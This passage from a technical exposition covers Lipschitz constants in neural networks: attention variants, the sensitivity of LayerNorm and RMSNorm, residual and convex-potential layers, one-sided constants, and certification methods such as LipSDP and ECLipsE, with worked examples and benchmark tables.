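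Tied L2 attention gave up little accuracy in a test on character-level language modelling, where the models used a fixed learning rate and a lower loss is better. Dot-product attention reached its best loss, 1.017, with 8 layers and failed to train beyond 10. Tied L2 attention was worse in shallow models (1.168 against 1.061 with 2 layers) but trained stably up to 18 layers and reached 1.008 with 12. Dividing each L2 layer by its bound, which makes it nonexpansive, reduced accuracy much more, and that version needed 16 layers to reach 1.029, about what dot-product attention achieved with 4. Since the undivided version trained stably, stStability did not require Lipschitz constants below 1. The test used only one small dataset, and a tuned learning-rate schedule let deeper dot-product models train, though with somewhat worse performance.

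### Scaling by 1/d and normalizing queries and keys

Dot products can stay if something limits the size of the queries, keys and values. Suppose that each has a root mean square of at most 1, and that the layer divides scores by the query length d instead of √d. Let the size of a change be its largest root mean square over the tokens, and change the queries by a, the keys by b and the values by c. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, each score moves by at most a + b. The absolute changes in a token's weights then add up to at most a + b. (The factor here is 1 instead of 1/2 because the changes in the scores and in the weights use different norms.) Since no value is larger than 1, the output moves by at most

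a + b + c.

The bound does not depend on sequence length, partly because this norm takes the maximum over tokens instead of adding over all of them. With the usual division by √d, the bound would be √d(a + b) + c, which is 8(a + b) + c for queries of dimension 64.

The unit limit on the inputs prevents attention from focusing on a few tokens among many. Every score lies between −1 and 1, so the largest weight is at most e², about 7.4, times the smallest. Among 1,000 tokens, none can receive more than about 0.73% of the weight. Multiplying the scores by a factor τ restores the focus but also multiplies a + b in the bound by τ. A τ of about 3.5 is enough to give one token in 1,000 half the weight. Keeping the inputs within the unit limit also requires either control over the preceding weights or a normalization step with a Lipschitz constant of its own.

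Query-key normalization takes the second route. It rescales every query and key to length 1 inside the layer and multiplies their dot product by τ, so the scores stay between −τ and τ however large the tokens are. This alone does not make attention Lipschitz, because the values can still be arbitrarily large. In the three-token example, the derivative grows in proportion to t instead of t². Nair gives a global bound for a published variant, scaled cosine similarity attention, with terms in n²/√ε and n/√ε. Here ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and it appears in the bound because the division can be extremely sensitive near zero. The bound requires normalized values as well, though Nair's formula for the layer shows only the queries and keys normalized. For 1,000 tokens, ε = 10⁻⁶ and all other factors equal to 1, the bound is about 10⁹.

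### Why normalization is sensitive to small spreads

LayerNorm, the normalization layer in many transformers, handles each token separately. It subtracts the mean of the token's d entries, divides by their spread

s = √(variance + ε),

multiplies each coordinate by a trained factor γ and adds a trained offset. RMSNorm, a simpler version, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square of the entries.

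Normalization layers bound the length of the tokens entering attention, which attention's Lipschitz bounds require. RMSNorm's output is never longer than √d times the largest γ. In the randomly initialised GPT-2, which has d = 768, tokens entering attention had an average length of 27.7, which matches √768. Castin and her co-authors note that RMSNorm followed by attention is the same as projecting every token onto the unit sphere and then applying attention with rescaled weights, so their bound applies with R = 1. But the projection scales small changes to a token x by a factor of 1/‖x‖, so a bound for RMSNorm and attention together must include that factor.

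The same inverse dependence holds for any scale-invariant layer. If N(αx) = N(x) for every positive α, differentiating both sides with respect to x gives J(αx) = J(x)/α, so a token ten times smaller has a Jacobian ten times larger. With ε = 0, LayerNorm maps (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30) to the same output, but the input change needed to produce a given change in that output is ten times smaller for (1, 2, 3).

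The exact Jacobian of LayerNorm shows which directions matter:

J = (1/s) · diag(γ) · (C − zzᵀ/(ds²)),

where z is the token minus its mean and C is the matrix that subtracts the mean. The bracket sends a shift of all the entries by the same amount to zero. It multiplies a change along z, which rescales the token's deviations from its mean, by ε/s², which is normally tiny. It leaves every other direction unchanged. Its norm is therefore at most 1, and the Jacobian norm is at most the largest |γ| divided by s. With every γ equal to 1 and at least three coordinates, the norm is exactly 1/s.

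LayerNorm's local Lipschitz constant depends on the spread of a token's entries, not on the token's norm. With ε = 10⁻⁶ and γ = 1, the constant is 1.22 at (1, 2, 3), 0.12 at (10, 20, 30) and 1,000 at (100, 100, 100), where the entries are equal and the denominator is √ε. RMSNorm divides by the root mean square, which is 100 at that last token, so its constant there is only 0.01 and becomes large only for tokens near zero.

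Buehlmaier tested whether the law holds for a whole transformer block, which contains attention, a small dense network and two LayerNorms. The block had random weights and took 16 tokens of 32 numbers each. Starting from a settled state of a loop, Buehlmaier multiplied the block's input by factors as small as 0.003 and each time computed the block's local constant, the largest singular value of its Jacobian. The constant ranged from 0.24 to 981, but its product with the smallest token spread stayed between 2.2 and 4.2. The product is not exactly constant because the second LayerNorm receives the sum of the input and the attention output, and the attention output does not shrink with the input.

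The smallest spread matters because LayerNorm normalizes each token separately, so one nearly constant token can make the whole block sensitive even when the average token size looks normal. Buehlmaier therefore recommends monitoring the smallest spread at the inputs to the normalizers. When the loop's fixed external input kept its natural scale and only the state shrank, the smallest spread stopped falling at about 0.8 and the constant levelled off near 4. The external input does not guarantee such a limit, however, because for a state constructed to cancel it, the local constant was about 38,000 and only ε kept it finite.

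### What epsilon does to a global bound

LayerNorm has a global Lipschitz constant only because ε keeps s from falling below √ε; without ε, s could be arbitrarily close to zero. The constant is at most the largest |γ| divided by √ε. *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025) and *A Qualitative Test-Risk Mechanism for Scaling Behavior in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026) both use ε this way to show that the layer is globally Lipschitz. *Mitigating Transformer Overconfidence via Lipschitz Regularization* (Ye, Ma and colleagues, 2023) derives a similar bound in the largest-coordinate norm, with an extra factor equal to the token width.

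For ε = 10⁻⁶ and γ = 1, each normalization layer has a Euclidean Lipschitz bound of 1,000. In a transformer with 24 blocks and two normalization layers per block, normalization alone multiplies the product bound by 10¹⁴⁴. If the entries of every token had a standard deviation of 1, the same 48 layers would contribute a factor of about 1. The global bound is accurate for a token with identical entries, but the product bound applies that value to every token at every layer.

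Raising ε lowers the bound but weakens the normalization. At ε = 1, the constant is at most 1 when γ = 1, but the layer reduces a token's standard deviation from 1 to 0.71 and leaves a standard deviation of 0.1 almost unchanged. A designer can instead prove or enforce a minimum token variance v₀. *Power law graph attention* (2026) bounds the resulting constant by the largest |γ| divided by √(v₀ + ε). A minimum variance of 0.25 would cut the limit from 1,000 to 2, provided that every token has at least this variance for all inputs the guarantee covers.

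Batch normalization, common in image networks, avoids this problem once training ends, because it then divides each channel by a stored standard deviation instead of one computed from the current input. The layer is therefore a fixed linear map plus an offset, and its Lipschitz constant is the largest value of |γ|/√(σ² + ε) over the channels. During training, the layer computes its statistics from the current batch, so one example's output depends on the others and no such constant applies to a single example.

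## Residual connections and depth

Deep networks rarely chain such layers directly. Most use residual connections around blocks of a few layers, so that one step of the network computes

G(x) = x + F(x).

A residual layer computes x + F(x), where the unchanged copy of x is the skip path and the block F is the branch. Kaiming He and colleagues introduced residual connections in 2016 to keep gradients from vanishing in very deep image classifiers. With these connections, a layer's Lipschitz constant depends on how the branch's output lines up with its input, as well as on the size of the branch.

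### Upper and lower bounds

Suppose that F has Lipschitz constant L and that two inputs are one unit apart. The skip path keeps them one unit apart, and the branch contributes a gap of at most L. If both gaps point the same way, the outputs are at most 1 + L apart. If they point in opposite directions, the outputs are at least 1 − L apart. Scaling to any distance gives

(1 − L)‖x − y‖ ≤ ‖G(x) − G(y)‖ ≤ (1 + L)‖x − y‖.

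The upper bound is the addition rule. The lower bound is informative only when L is below 1, and it then rules out two different inputs having the same output. In that case G also has an inverse. To recover x from an output y, start at x₀ = y and repeat

xₖ₊₁ = y − F(xₖ).

This update is a contraction, so by Banach's theorem it converges to the only solution of x + F(x) = y. The inverse has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/(1 − L). Kim and colleagues note that the argument works in any p-norm.

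Behrmann, Grathwohl and colleagues (2018) used this result to build image classifiers in *Invertible Residual Networks*. They capped the spectral norm of every convolution at about c, using power iteration, and checked after training that every branch had a Lipschitz constant below 1. Each branch contains three convolutions, so its constant is at most about c³. The last column of the table is (1 + c³)⁵⁴, the product over the network's 54 blocks.

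| Cap c | Branch bound c³ | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-100 error | Bound for 54 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6.69% | 23.97% | – |
| 0.9 | 0.729 | 6.78% | 24.58% | 7 × 10¹² |
| 0.7 | 0.343 | 6.93% | 25.99% | 8 × 10⁶ |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 8.71% | 29.45% | 580 |

Making the network invertible reduced accuracy only slightly at c = 0.9, and 5 to 20 iterations per block recovered the input images with no visible error. The guarantee is much weaker in the forward direction, where the bound still allows enormous growth.

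A branch constant below 1 is sufficient for invertibility but not necessary. For example, the branch F(x) = 2x has constant 2, but the residual block outputs x + 2x = 3x, which is easy to invert. Behrmann and colleagues found that an unconstrained network happened to be invertible after training on handwritten digits, but unconstrained networks trained on CIFAR-10 were not.

The lower bound also limits how much gradients can shrink. The Jacobian of a residual layer is the identity plus the Jacobian of F, so when L is below 1, all its singular values lie between 1 − L and 1 + L. When the weights are very small, a residual layer passes the gradient on almost unchanged, whereas a plain layer nearly erases it.

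### Growth with depth and two remedies

A branch with Lipschitz constant 1 never increases a distance, but adding it to the skip path gives a bound of 2. The product bound therefore doubles at every layer and reaches about 17 million after 24 layers and 10³⁰ after 100. Newhouse and colleagues give an example where this doubling occurs: each branch returns its input, so every layer computes 2x. If the activations have constant at most 1, capping every weight matrix at norm 1 makes a plain chain of layers nonexpansive, but not a residual network.

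One remedy is to multiply each branch by 1/N, where N is the number of layers. If every branch has a constant of at most c, the product bound becomes

(1 + c/N)ᴺ ≤ eᶜ,

because 1 + u never exceeds eᵘ. For c = 1, this caps growth at 2.72 at any depth. The lower bound improves too. A stack of 100 such layers shrinks no distance below 0.366 of its original size.

The bound on the network's Lipschitz constant stays finite as the number of layers N grows only if the weight on each residual branch shrinks at least as fast as 1/N. With a weight of 1/√N and a branch Lipschitz constant of c = 1, the bound for 100 layers is 1.1¹⁰⁰, about 13,800, and it keeps rising with depth. With a weight of 1/N, the bound is capped at eᶜ, which is still about 22,000 at c = 10.

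The other remedy is to take a weighted average of the input and the branch, a convex combination:

(1 − α)x + αF(x), with α between 0 and 1.

The residual connection (1 − α)x + αf(x), where f has Lipschitz constant L, has a constant of at most (1 − α) + αL. If L is at most 1, so is this bound, and a stack of any depth is nonexpansive. Newhouse and colleagues used α = 1/N for N layers, following earlier work by Large and colleagues. The weighting also weakens the skip path. With α = 1/N, the direct copy of the original input reaches the end with a weight of about 0.37 when N is large, but with α fixed at 1/2, ten layers reduce it to less than a thousandth.

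If L exceeds 1, the convex combination with α = 1/N limits growth to at most e^(L−1), which can still be huge. For example, if each branch multiplies by two matrices of norm 8, L can be 64. In a 12-layer network, each layer then has a bound of 6.25, and the product of these bounds is about 3.6 × 10⁹. Newhouse and colleagues faced this problem because they could not reach high accuracy while holding every branch to a constant of 1.

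In operator theory, an averaged operator is a convex combination of the identity and a nonexpansive map, with the weight α strictly between 0 and 1. According to Chouzenoux, Della Valle and Pesquet (2024), in *Stability Bounds for the Unfolded Forward-Backward Algorithm*, its main advantage is that repeating it leads to a fixed point whenever one exists, which a merely nonexpansive map does not guarantee. For instance, averaging a quarter-turn equally with the identity multiplies every point's distance from the centre by about 0.71 per step. This property is useful when a network repeats a block.

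### The one-sided Lipschitz constant

The bound 1 + L uses only the size of the branch. The branches F(x) = x and F(x) = −x both have constant 1, but adding the first to the input doubles every distance, while adding the second sends every input to zero. The one-sided Lipschitz constant distinguishes them. It is the smallest number ν for which

⟨F(x) − F(y), x − y⟩ ≤ ν‖x − y‖²

holds for every pair of inputs, where the angle brackets stand for the dot product. The left side is positive when the branch pushes two points apart and negative when it pulls them together. The constant is 1 for F(x) = x and −1 for F(x) = −x, and in general it lies between −L and L.

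For a differentiable branch with Jacobian J, ν is the largest eigenvalue that the symmetric part of the Jacobian, (J + Jᵀ)/2, has at any input. The logarithmic norm extends the idea to other norms. Davydov, Jafarpour and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Euclidean Monotone Operator Theory and Applications*, define it as

μ(J) = limit of (‖I + hJ‖ − 1)/h as h falls to zero,

where I is the identity matrix. This is the rate at which the norm of a residual layer moves away from 1 as the weight h on its branch increases from zero. Dahlquist and Lozinskii introduced it in 1958, and its largest value over all inputs is the one-sided constant in the chosen norm.

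### Residual layers as steps of a differential equation

Both men were studying differential equations, and a residual layer is closely related to one. The equation dx/dt = F(x) describes a point that moves with velocity F(x), and F is then a vector field. The simplest way to solve it numerically is Euler's method, which follows the current velocity for a short time h and then computes the velocity again:

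xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + hF(xₖ).

A residual layer with weight h on its branch is an Euler step of size h along a vector field. Depth corresponds to time, so N layers cover a total time T = Nh. If the parameters differ between layers, the vector field changes over time.

In the differential equation, the squared distance between two moving points changes at the rate 2⟨F(x) − F(y), x − y⟩, which is at most 2ν times the squared distance. Ehrhardt, Murari and Sherry (2025), in *Stable neural networks and connections to continuous dynamical systems*, use this to show that the distance grows by a factor of at most e^(νt) after time t. The ordinary Lipschitz constant L gives the looser bound e^(Lt). The difference comes from the skew-symmetric part of the Jacobian, (J − Jᵀ)/2, which moves nearby points at right angles to the line between them, so it does not affect how fast the distance grows.

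A network takes finite steps, which can expand distances that the differential equation preserves. The table shows three branches, each with a weight of 0.1. The addition rule gives each a bound of 1.1 per layer and about 13,800 for 100 layers.

| Branch F(x) | L | ν | Constant of one layer | Constant of 100 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 13,800 |
| −x | 1 | −1 | 0.9 | 0.00003 |
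| x turned by 90° | 1 | 0 | 1.005 | 1.64 |

The 90° turn is a rotation field. In the differential equation, each point circles the centre at a fixed distance. An Euler step of size h goes straight along the tangent and ends slightly outside the circle. By Pythagoras, it multiplies distances by √(1 + h²), so 100 steps of 0.1 multiply them by 1.01⁵⁰ ≈ 1.64. Taking 1,000 steps of 0.01 over the same total time reduces this factor to 1.05, although the addition rule still gives a bound of about 21,000. With h = 1, as in an ordinary residual network, 100 layers would multiply distances by about 10¹⁵.

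Other update rules avoid this outward drift. Ehrhardt and colleagues describe the symplectic Euler method, which updates one coordinate and then uses its new value to update the other. For the rotation field, it keeps the distance from the centre within fixed limits for any step size below 2. The midpoint rule, which evaluates the field halfway between the old and new points, preserves distances exactly. Evaluating the field at the new point instead shrinks distances by a factor of √(1 + h²) per step, the opposite fault to Euler's method.

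### Convex-potential layers

Meunier, Delattre and colleagues (2021), in *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks*, designed a residual layer whose branch can be large without expanding distances:

G(x) = x − (2/‖W‖²) Wᵀσ(Wx + b).

Here σ is an activation function whose slope stays between 0 and 1, such as ReLU. The product Wᵀσ(Wx + b) is the gradient of a convex function, called the potential, so the layer takes a gradient descent step on the potential.

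The branch has a bound of 2, since W and its transpose contribute ‖W‖² and the factor in front divides by that amount and doubles the result. The addition rule therefore gives 3 for the layer, but the true constant is at most 1. To see why, replace the factor 2/‖W‖² with a general step h. The Jacobian is then

I − hWᵀDW,

where D is a diagonal matrix of activation slopes. The matrix WᵀDW is symmetric, with eigenvalues between 0 and ‖W‖², so the eigenvalues of the Jacobian lie between 1 − h‖W‖² and 1. They stay between −1 and 1 as long as h is at most 2/‖W‖², and for a symmetric matrix the largest absolute eigenvalue is the spectral norm.

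In the simplest case, x is a single number, W = 1 and b = 0. The layer computes x − 2max(0, x), which equals −|x| and has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1. For 100 such layers, the addition rule would give a bound of about 5 × 10⁴⁷, but the true constant cannot exceed 1. A nonexpansive layer can lose information, as this one does by giving x and −x the same output. With a step below 1/‖W‖², the branch has a constant below 1, so the layer is invertible.

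Underestimating ‖W‖ can break the guarantee because it makes the step too long. If power iteration returned a value 3.3% too low, the layer's constant could reach 1.14. Meunier and colleagues therefore ran one iteration per update in training but 100 before certifying a network. They trained stacks of up to 1,000 convolutional layers without batch normalization or gradient clipping, although the extra depth did not improve accuracy.

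### How long a step can be

For a general branch, the permitted step depends on both the ordinary and the one-sided constant. Suppose that ν = −m for some positive m, so that the branch always pulls points together. *A Learning Stability Profile for Finite-Dimensional Learning Dynamics* (2025) gives the bound

‖I + hJ‖² ≤ 1 − 2hm + h²L².

The inward pull lowers the bound by 2hm, and overshooting raises it by h²L². The layer is a contraction if h is below 2m/L². For F(x) = −x, m and L are both 1, so the condition allows any step below 2, which is the exact limit. For the rotation field, m is zero, so the condition allows no positive step, and every Euler step does expand distances.

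The same calculation works for any ν and shows what the one-sided constant adds to 1/N scaling. If N layers cover a total time T with steps of T/N, their combined growth is at most

exp(νT + L²T²/(2N)).

As N increases, the second term goes to zero and the bound approaches e^(νT) instead of e^(LT). For the rotation field with T = 10 and N = 100, the bound is 1.65 and the true growth is 1.64.

These two constants do not capture whether the branch's Jacobian is symmetric, which affects how large a step is safe. A convex-potential layer can have ν = 0, for instance where some ReLUs are inactive, and the general condition then permits no step. The layer is still safe for steps up to 2/L because its Jacobian is symmetric. Symmetry can also allow much longer steps when the pull is strictly inward. With m = 1 and L = 10, the limit is 0.02 for a general branch and 0.2 for the gradient of a convex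 potential.

### The effect of the norm

The norm also affects which steps are safe. If length means the largest absolute coordinate (the ∞-norm), the logarithmic norm of J is the largest value of

Jᵢᵢ + the sum of |Jᵢⱼ| over all j other than i

among its rows. The 1-norm, which adds up the absolute coordinates, uses columns instead. In both cases the formula matches the ordinary matrix norm except that the diagonal entry keeps its sign, so a coordinate that pulls itself back can offset the influence of the others.

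Davydov and colleagues proved that in these norms, a one-sided constant of −c, with c at least zero, gives a layer constant of at most 1 − hc for every step h up to 1/r. Here r is the largest value of −Jᵢᵢ, which measures how strongly coordinate i damps itself. The bound has no h² term, so even when c = 0, the layer constant is at most 1 for some positive step. No such guarantee exists in the Euclidean norm, as the rotation field shows.

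Consider a layer that moves the first of two coordinates towards the second:

(a, b) becomes ((1 − h)a + hb, b).

For h up to 1, the layer never increases the largest coordinate difference, so it is nonexpansive in the ∞-norm. It can expand Euclidean distances, because a change of 1 in b also changes the first coordinate by h, giving a combined change of length √(1 + h²). However many of these layers are stacked, together they stretch a Euclidean distance by at most √2. In general, multiplying an ∞-norm Lipschitz bound for a stack of width d by √d gives a Euclidean bound. This factor is 32 for a width of 1,024 and does not depend on depth.

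Kuang and Lin (2026), in *Incremental stability in p=1 and p=∞*, showed exactly which vector fields satisfy the condition ν ≤ 0 in these norms. A Lipschitz field does so if and only if it has the form

F(x) = −γx + φ(x),

where φ has a Lipschitz constant of at most γ. For a positive γ, an Euler step of length h up to 1/γ gives (1 − hγ)x + hγ(φ(x)/γ), which is a convex combination of the input and a nonexpansive map. The second scaling remedy therefore covers every suitable branch in the 1-norm and the ∞-norm, but not in the Euclidean norm, where the rotation field has ν = 0 and does not fit the form.

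These norms are quick to check, since the row and column sums of a d × d matrix take only about d² operations, but they rule out some useful behaviour. Kuang and Lin proved that a rotating two-dimensional linear field can satisfy the condition only if it decays at least as fast as it turns, even after a linear change of coordinates. They tested trained fields only on a two-dimensional flow and a four-node model of opinions, so the value of the approach for large networks remains unknown.

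### Choosing the structure of a branch

A designer who limits only the Lipschitz constant of a residual branch must keep that constant small or average the branch with the input to prevent the layer from expanding distances. Constraining the branch's structure as well can allow a much larger constant. A branch that follows the negative gradient of a convex potential can have a constant of 2 without the layer expanding any distance. A linear rotational branch can have an arbitrarily large constant if the layer uses the midpoint rule. Meunier and colleagues point out that a field whose Jacobian is skew-symmetric everywhere must be linear, so rotation alone cannot supply a network's nonlinearity. They propose combining a gradient part with a linear rotation and using a different kind of step for each.

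Individual layers can expand distances if others contract them enough to compensate. *Dynamical systems' based neural networks* (2022) pairs a vector field that expands at a rate of at most L for time s with one that contracts at a rate of at least m for time t. The pair is nonexpansive if mt is at least Ls. For example, expansion at rate 1 for one unit of time is offset by contraction at rate 0.5 for two units. This condition applies to the exact differential equations, so the discrete layers still need suitably short steps.

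Attention can have a gradient structure too. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb, 2026) uses the same matrix A for the scores and the values, and subtracts the attention output from the token being updated. With the other tokens y held fixed, the update is a gradient descent step on a convex function, and it is nonexpansive if the step size is at most 2 divided by the largest ‖Ay‖². For the tokens 0, 10 and −10 from the previous section, with A = 1, the largest step size is 0.02. At a query of 0, the attention output has a slope of 66.7, so the layer has a slope of 1 − 0.02 × 66.7, or about −0.33. The guarantee covers only changes to the query. When the other tokens change, the Lipschitz constant is finite but can exceed 1. The permitted step size also shrinks with the square of the other tokens' size.

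These structures restrict what a network can represent, though how much depends on the rest of the design. Meunier and colleagues show that no stack of linear convex-potential layers, however deep, can approximate certain nonexpansive linear maps. Furuya and colleagues, however, study transformers that first map their input to a wider space and finally reduce it to one number. They prove that, on a bounded region, these transformers can approximate any single-output function whose Lipschitz constant is 1 in the query and a fixed finite value in the context.

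A strongly negative one-sided constant is also undesirable, because too much contraction erases the differences between inputs. Hamiltonian networks, which Ehrhardt and colleagues also describe, use fields that conserve an energy and update rules that keep the Jacobian norm of the whole stack at 1 or more. The gradient therefore does not vanish in at least one direction at any depth, but this property does not prevent it from growing in others.

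Most standard blocks lack this structure. A typical dense branch computes W₂σ(W₁x) with two independent matrices, and reversing the sign of W₂ can turn a branch that pulls inputs together into one that pushes them apart, without changing any norm. Capping the norms therefore cannot guarantee a Lipschitz constant below 1 + L. The convex-potential layer gets its stronger guarantee by setting W₂ to a negative multiple of W₁ᵀ, which leaves the branch with about half as many free weights.

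## Tighter bounds for a whole network

The product bound ignores any cancellation between layers. Once the weights are known, a designer can analyse neighbouring layers together and often prove a much lower bound than the product of their norms. A small network shows what there is to gain:

f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x).

The network f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) has one input, two hidden neurons and one output. It equals 0 up to x = −1, rises linearly to 1 at x = 0 and stays there, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. The first weight matrix is the column (1, 1) and the second is the row (1, −1). Each has norm √2, so the product bound is 2. If the minus sign were a plus, the bound would still be 2, and it would be exact.

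### Why exact computation does not scale

A ReLU network is linear on any region where no neuron switches on or off. Its Lipschitz constant is the largest Jacobian norm over the on/off patterns that occur, and 100 hidden neurons allow up to 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, about 10³⁰. Virmaux and Scaman proved in 2018 that computing the Euclidean constant exactly is NP-hard, even with one hidden layer. Unless P equals NP, no algorithm can do it for every network in time polynomial in the network's size.

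Jordan and Dimakis (2020) proved in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks* that approximation is also hard for the 1-norm and the ∞-norm. Under the exponential time hypothesis, a standard conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate within a factor of d^(1−c) of the true value for any positive c, where d is the length of the network's description. When d is a million and c is 0.1, this factor is about 250,000. The proof relies on the difficulty of approximating another problem, finding the largest set of vertices in a graph with no two joined by an edge. The result concerns the worst networks of each size, so some methods may still do well on the networks people actually train.

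### LipSDP

LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019, finds a bound by semidefinite programming. In a semidefinite program, the entries of a matrix depend linearly on some unknowns, and the solver looks for the best values for which the matrix has no negative eigenvalues. These problems are convex, so a solver can't get stuck at a poor local optimum.

Take one hidden layer, f(x) = W₂φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, with an activation φ whose slope stays between 0 and 1, such as ReLU or tanh. Let two inputs differ by Δx. The inputs to the hidden neurons then differ by Δv = W₁Δx, their outputs by some Δz, and the network's outputs by W₂Δz. The slope limits put each Δzᵢ between 0 and Δvᵢ, so

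Δzᵢ(Δvᵢ − Δzᵢ) ≥ 0.

Multiply each of these inequalities by a number λᵢ ≥ 0, called a multiplier, and add them up. With the multipliers on the diagonal of a matrix Λ, the sum is

ΔzᵀΛ(W₁Δx − Δz) ≥ 0.

The aim is to prove that L²‖Δx‖² − ‖W₂Δz‖² is never negative. It is enough to prove this after subtracting twice the sum, which can only make the expression smaller:

L²‖Δx‖² − ‖W₂Δz‖² − 2ΔzᵀΛ(W₁Δx − Δz) ≥ 0 for all Δx and Δz.

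The remaining condition no longer involves the activation function. It requires the matrix with block rows (L²I, −W₁ᵀΛ) and (−ΛW₁, 2Λ − W₂ᵀW₂) to have no negative eigenvalues. L² and the multipliers in Λ both enter this matrix linearly, so a solver can minimize L².

For the small network, setting both multipliers and L to 1 turns the left side into (Δx − Δz₁ − Δz₂)², which is never negative. LipSDP therefore certifies the exact constant, 1. For any network with one hidden layer, setting every multiplier to ‖W₂‖² certifies the product bound, so the best multipliers never give a looser bound than the product.

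The original version also mistakenly allowed entries off the diagonal of Λ, which link pairs of neurons. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) keeps Λ diagonal because Pauli and others had published counterexamples to the full-matrix form. The small network is another counterexample. Adding the matrix with rows (1/2, −1/2) and (−1/2, 1/2) to Λ cancels the W₂ᵀW₂ term, and the condition then certifies every positive L, however small. The added matrix assumes that the difference between two neurons' outputs obeys the same slope limits as a single neuron. But when x moves from −1 to 0, both neurons' inputs rise by 1 and only the first neuron's output changes, so the difference between their outputs changes while the difference between their inputs does not.

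A deeper network needs one multiplier for each hidden neuron, and the matrix grows with the total number of neurons. Using one multiplier per layer takes less computation but gives looser bounds. ul Abdeen and colleagues point out that the condition is convex in the multipliers only while the weights stay fixed, which makes it awkward to impose during training. Some designers instead build layers that satisfy such a condition automatically.

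### Splitting the program by layer

Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, extend their 2024 method ECLipsE, which replaces the large matrix condition with a chain of small ones. It passes a matrix Mᵢ from each layer to the next, starting from M₀ = I, so that

‖Δx‖² ≥ ΔzᵢᵀMᵢΔzᵢ,

where Δzᵢ is the change in the outputs of layer i. In other words, Mᵢ gives a minimum size for the input change behind any given change at layer i. The product bound carries forward a single number, whereas Mᵢ also records which directions are easy to reach and which are not. For slopes between 0 and 1, the update is

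Mᵢ = Λᵢ − ¼ΛᵢWᵢMᵢ₋₁⁻¹WᵢᵀΛᵢ,

and the final bound for N weight matrices is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of W_N M_{N−1}⁻¹ W_Nᵀ.

The split itself loses no accuracy, because the large condition holds exactly when all the small ones do. ECLipsE loses accuracy because it chooses the multipliers one layer at a time and accounts for later layers only through the next weight matrix. A faster variant, ECLipsE-Fast, uses the same multiplier for every neuron in a layer and computes it from a formula that doesn't involve the next layer. For the small network, ECLipsE gives 1 and ECLipsE-Fast gives 1.41. When ul Abdeen and colleagues split LipSDP into fully independent conditions, with no matrix passed between them, the best value for each layer is its squared spectral norm, so the result is the product bound again.

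Xu and Sivaranjani tested these methods on random networks with five inputs and two outputs. The first two columns below are for ReLU networks with 40 neurons per layer. The last column is for a network with 100 neurons per layer and ELU activations, a smoother variant of ReLU. The local method in the last row covers only inputs within distance 1 of a chosen point.

| Method | 5 layers | 20 layers | 70 layers |
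|---|---|---|---|
| Product bound | 24.3 | 5,187 | 9.5 × 10¹⁴ |
| LipSDP, one multiplier per neuron | 3.77 (7 s) | 3.19 (51 s) | 37,483 (862 s) |
| ECLipsE | 4.94 (5 s) | 10.6 (23 s) | 96,936 (521 s) |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 8.69 (0.01 s) | 50.8 (0.03 s) | 3.3 × 10⁷ (0.4 s) |
| ECLipsE-Gen-Local, most accurate version | 4.57 (7 s) | 0.17 (32 s) | 11,026 (989 s) |

The LipSDP figure for 70 layers is a product of bounds on ten-layer pieces, because LipSDP was too slow for Xu and Sivaranjani to run on the whole network. Splitting a network this way makes the bound much looser. On a network of 60 layers with 60 neurons each, the split gave a bound of 24.7, while a single program for the whole network by Pauli and colleagues (2024) gave 3.4. That program ran out of time on nearly all the networks with 80 or more neurons per layer.

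The same kind of splitting helps when a network is part of a control system. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026) derives a stability condition whose size depends only on the widths of the last two layers. The condition accounts for some of the interaction between the network and the controlled system, which a single Lipschitz bound for the network would ignore.

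### Using an input region

ECLipsE-Gen-Local takes a ball of inputs, given by a centre and a radius r. At layer i, the square roots of the diagonal entries of WᵢMᵢ₋₁⁻¹Wᵢᵀ bound how fast the input to each neuron can change. Multiplying a neuron's bound by r gives an interval around its input at the centre, and this interval narrows the range of slopes its activation function can have. For example, if the input to a tanh neuron stays between 1 and 2, its slope lies between 0.07 and 0.42 instead of between 0 and 1. A ReLU whose interval is entirely positive has slope 1.

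When every slope in a layer has a single possible value, the layer is linear over the whole region, and the method merges it with the next layer by multiplying the matrices. The bound then fully reflects any cancellation between the two layers. Within 0.5 of x = 2, both neurons of the small network are on, so their contributions cancel and the bound is 0.

On one network of 40 layers with 100 neurons each, the local bound was 8.6 million times lower than the LipSDP bound computed from ten-layer pieces. But at five layers, LipSDP's bound for all inputs (3.77) is lower than the local bound (4.57), because LipSDP sets all its multipliers together.

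The region also has to be small for the bound to be tight. Xu and Sivaranjani varied the radius for a 30-layer network with 128 neurons per layer, whose product bound was 3.1 × 10¹⁰. The most accurate version of their method gave about 940,000 at radius 1, 85,000 at radius 1/5 and 0.009 at radius 1/25. At radius 1/3125 it gave 0.00154, which is exact because it equals the Jacobian norm at the centre. The fastest version still gave 600,000 at that radius. It uses a closed formula that requires widening every slope range to include 0, which discards the information that a neuron is on.

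On a trained digit classifier, the product bound was 236. At radius 1/2, the local bound was 59.96 at all twenty images tested, so the gain came from treating the layers together rather than from the location. At radius 1/256, the local bounds ranged from 5.5 to 9.7. The distance within which no change to the image could alter the predicted digit averaged 0.012, about six times the distance that the product bound guarantees.

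### Averaged operators

Combettes and Pesquet (2020) obtained bounds without an optimization problem. An activation φ with slopes between 0 and 1 is the average of the identity and the map Q(v) = 2φ(v) − v, whose slopes lie between −1 and 1. A network with one hidden layer is therefore the average of a purely linear path and a path through Q, which is nonexpansive. Its constant is at most

½‖W₂W₁‖ + ½‖W₂‖‖W₁‖.

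For the small network W₂W₁ is 0, so the bound is 1, which is exact again. With three weight matrices, the same expansion gives four terms:

¼(‖W₃W₂W₁‖ + ‖W₃‖‖W₂W₁‖ + ‖W₃W₂‖‖W₁‖ + ‖W₃‖‖W₂‖‖W₁‖).

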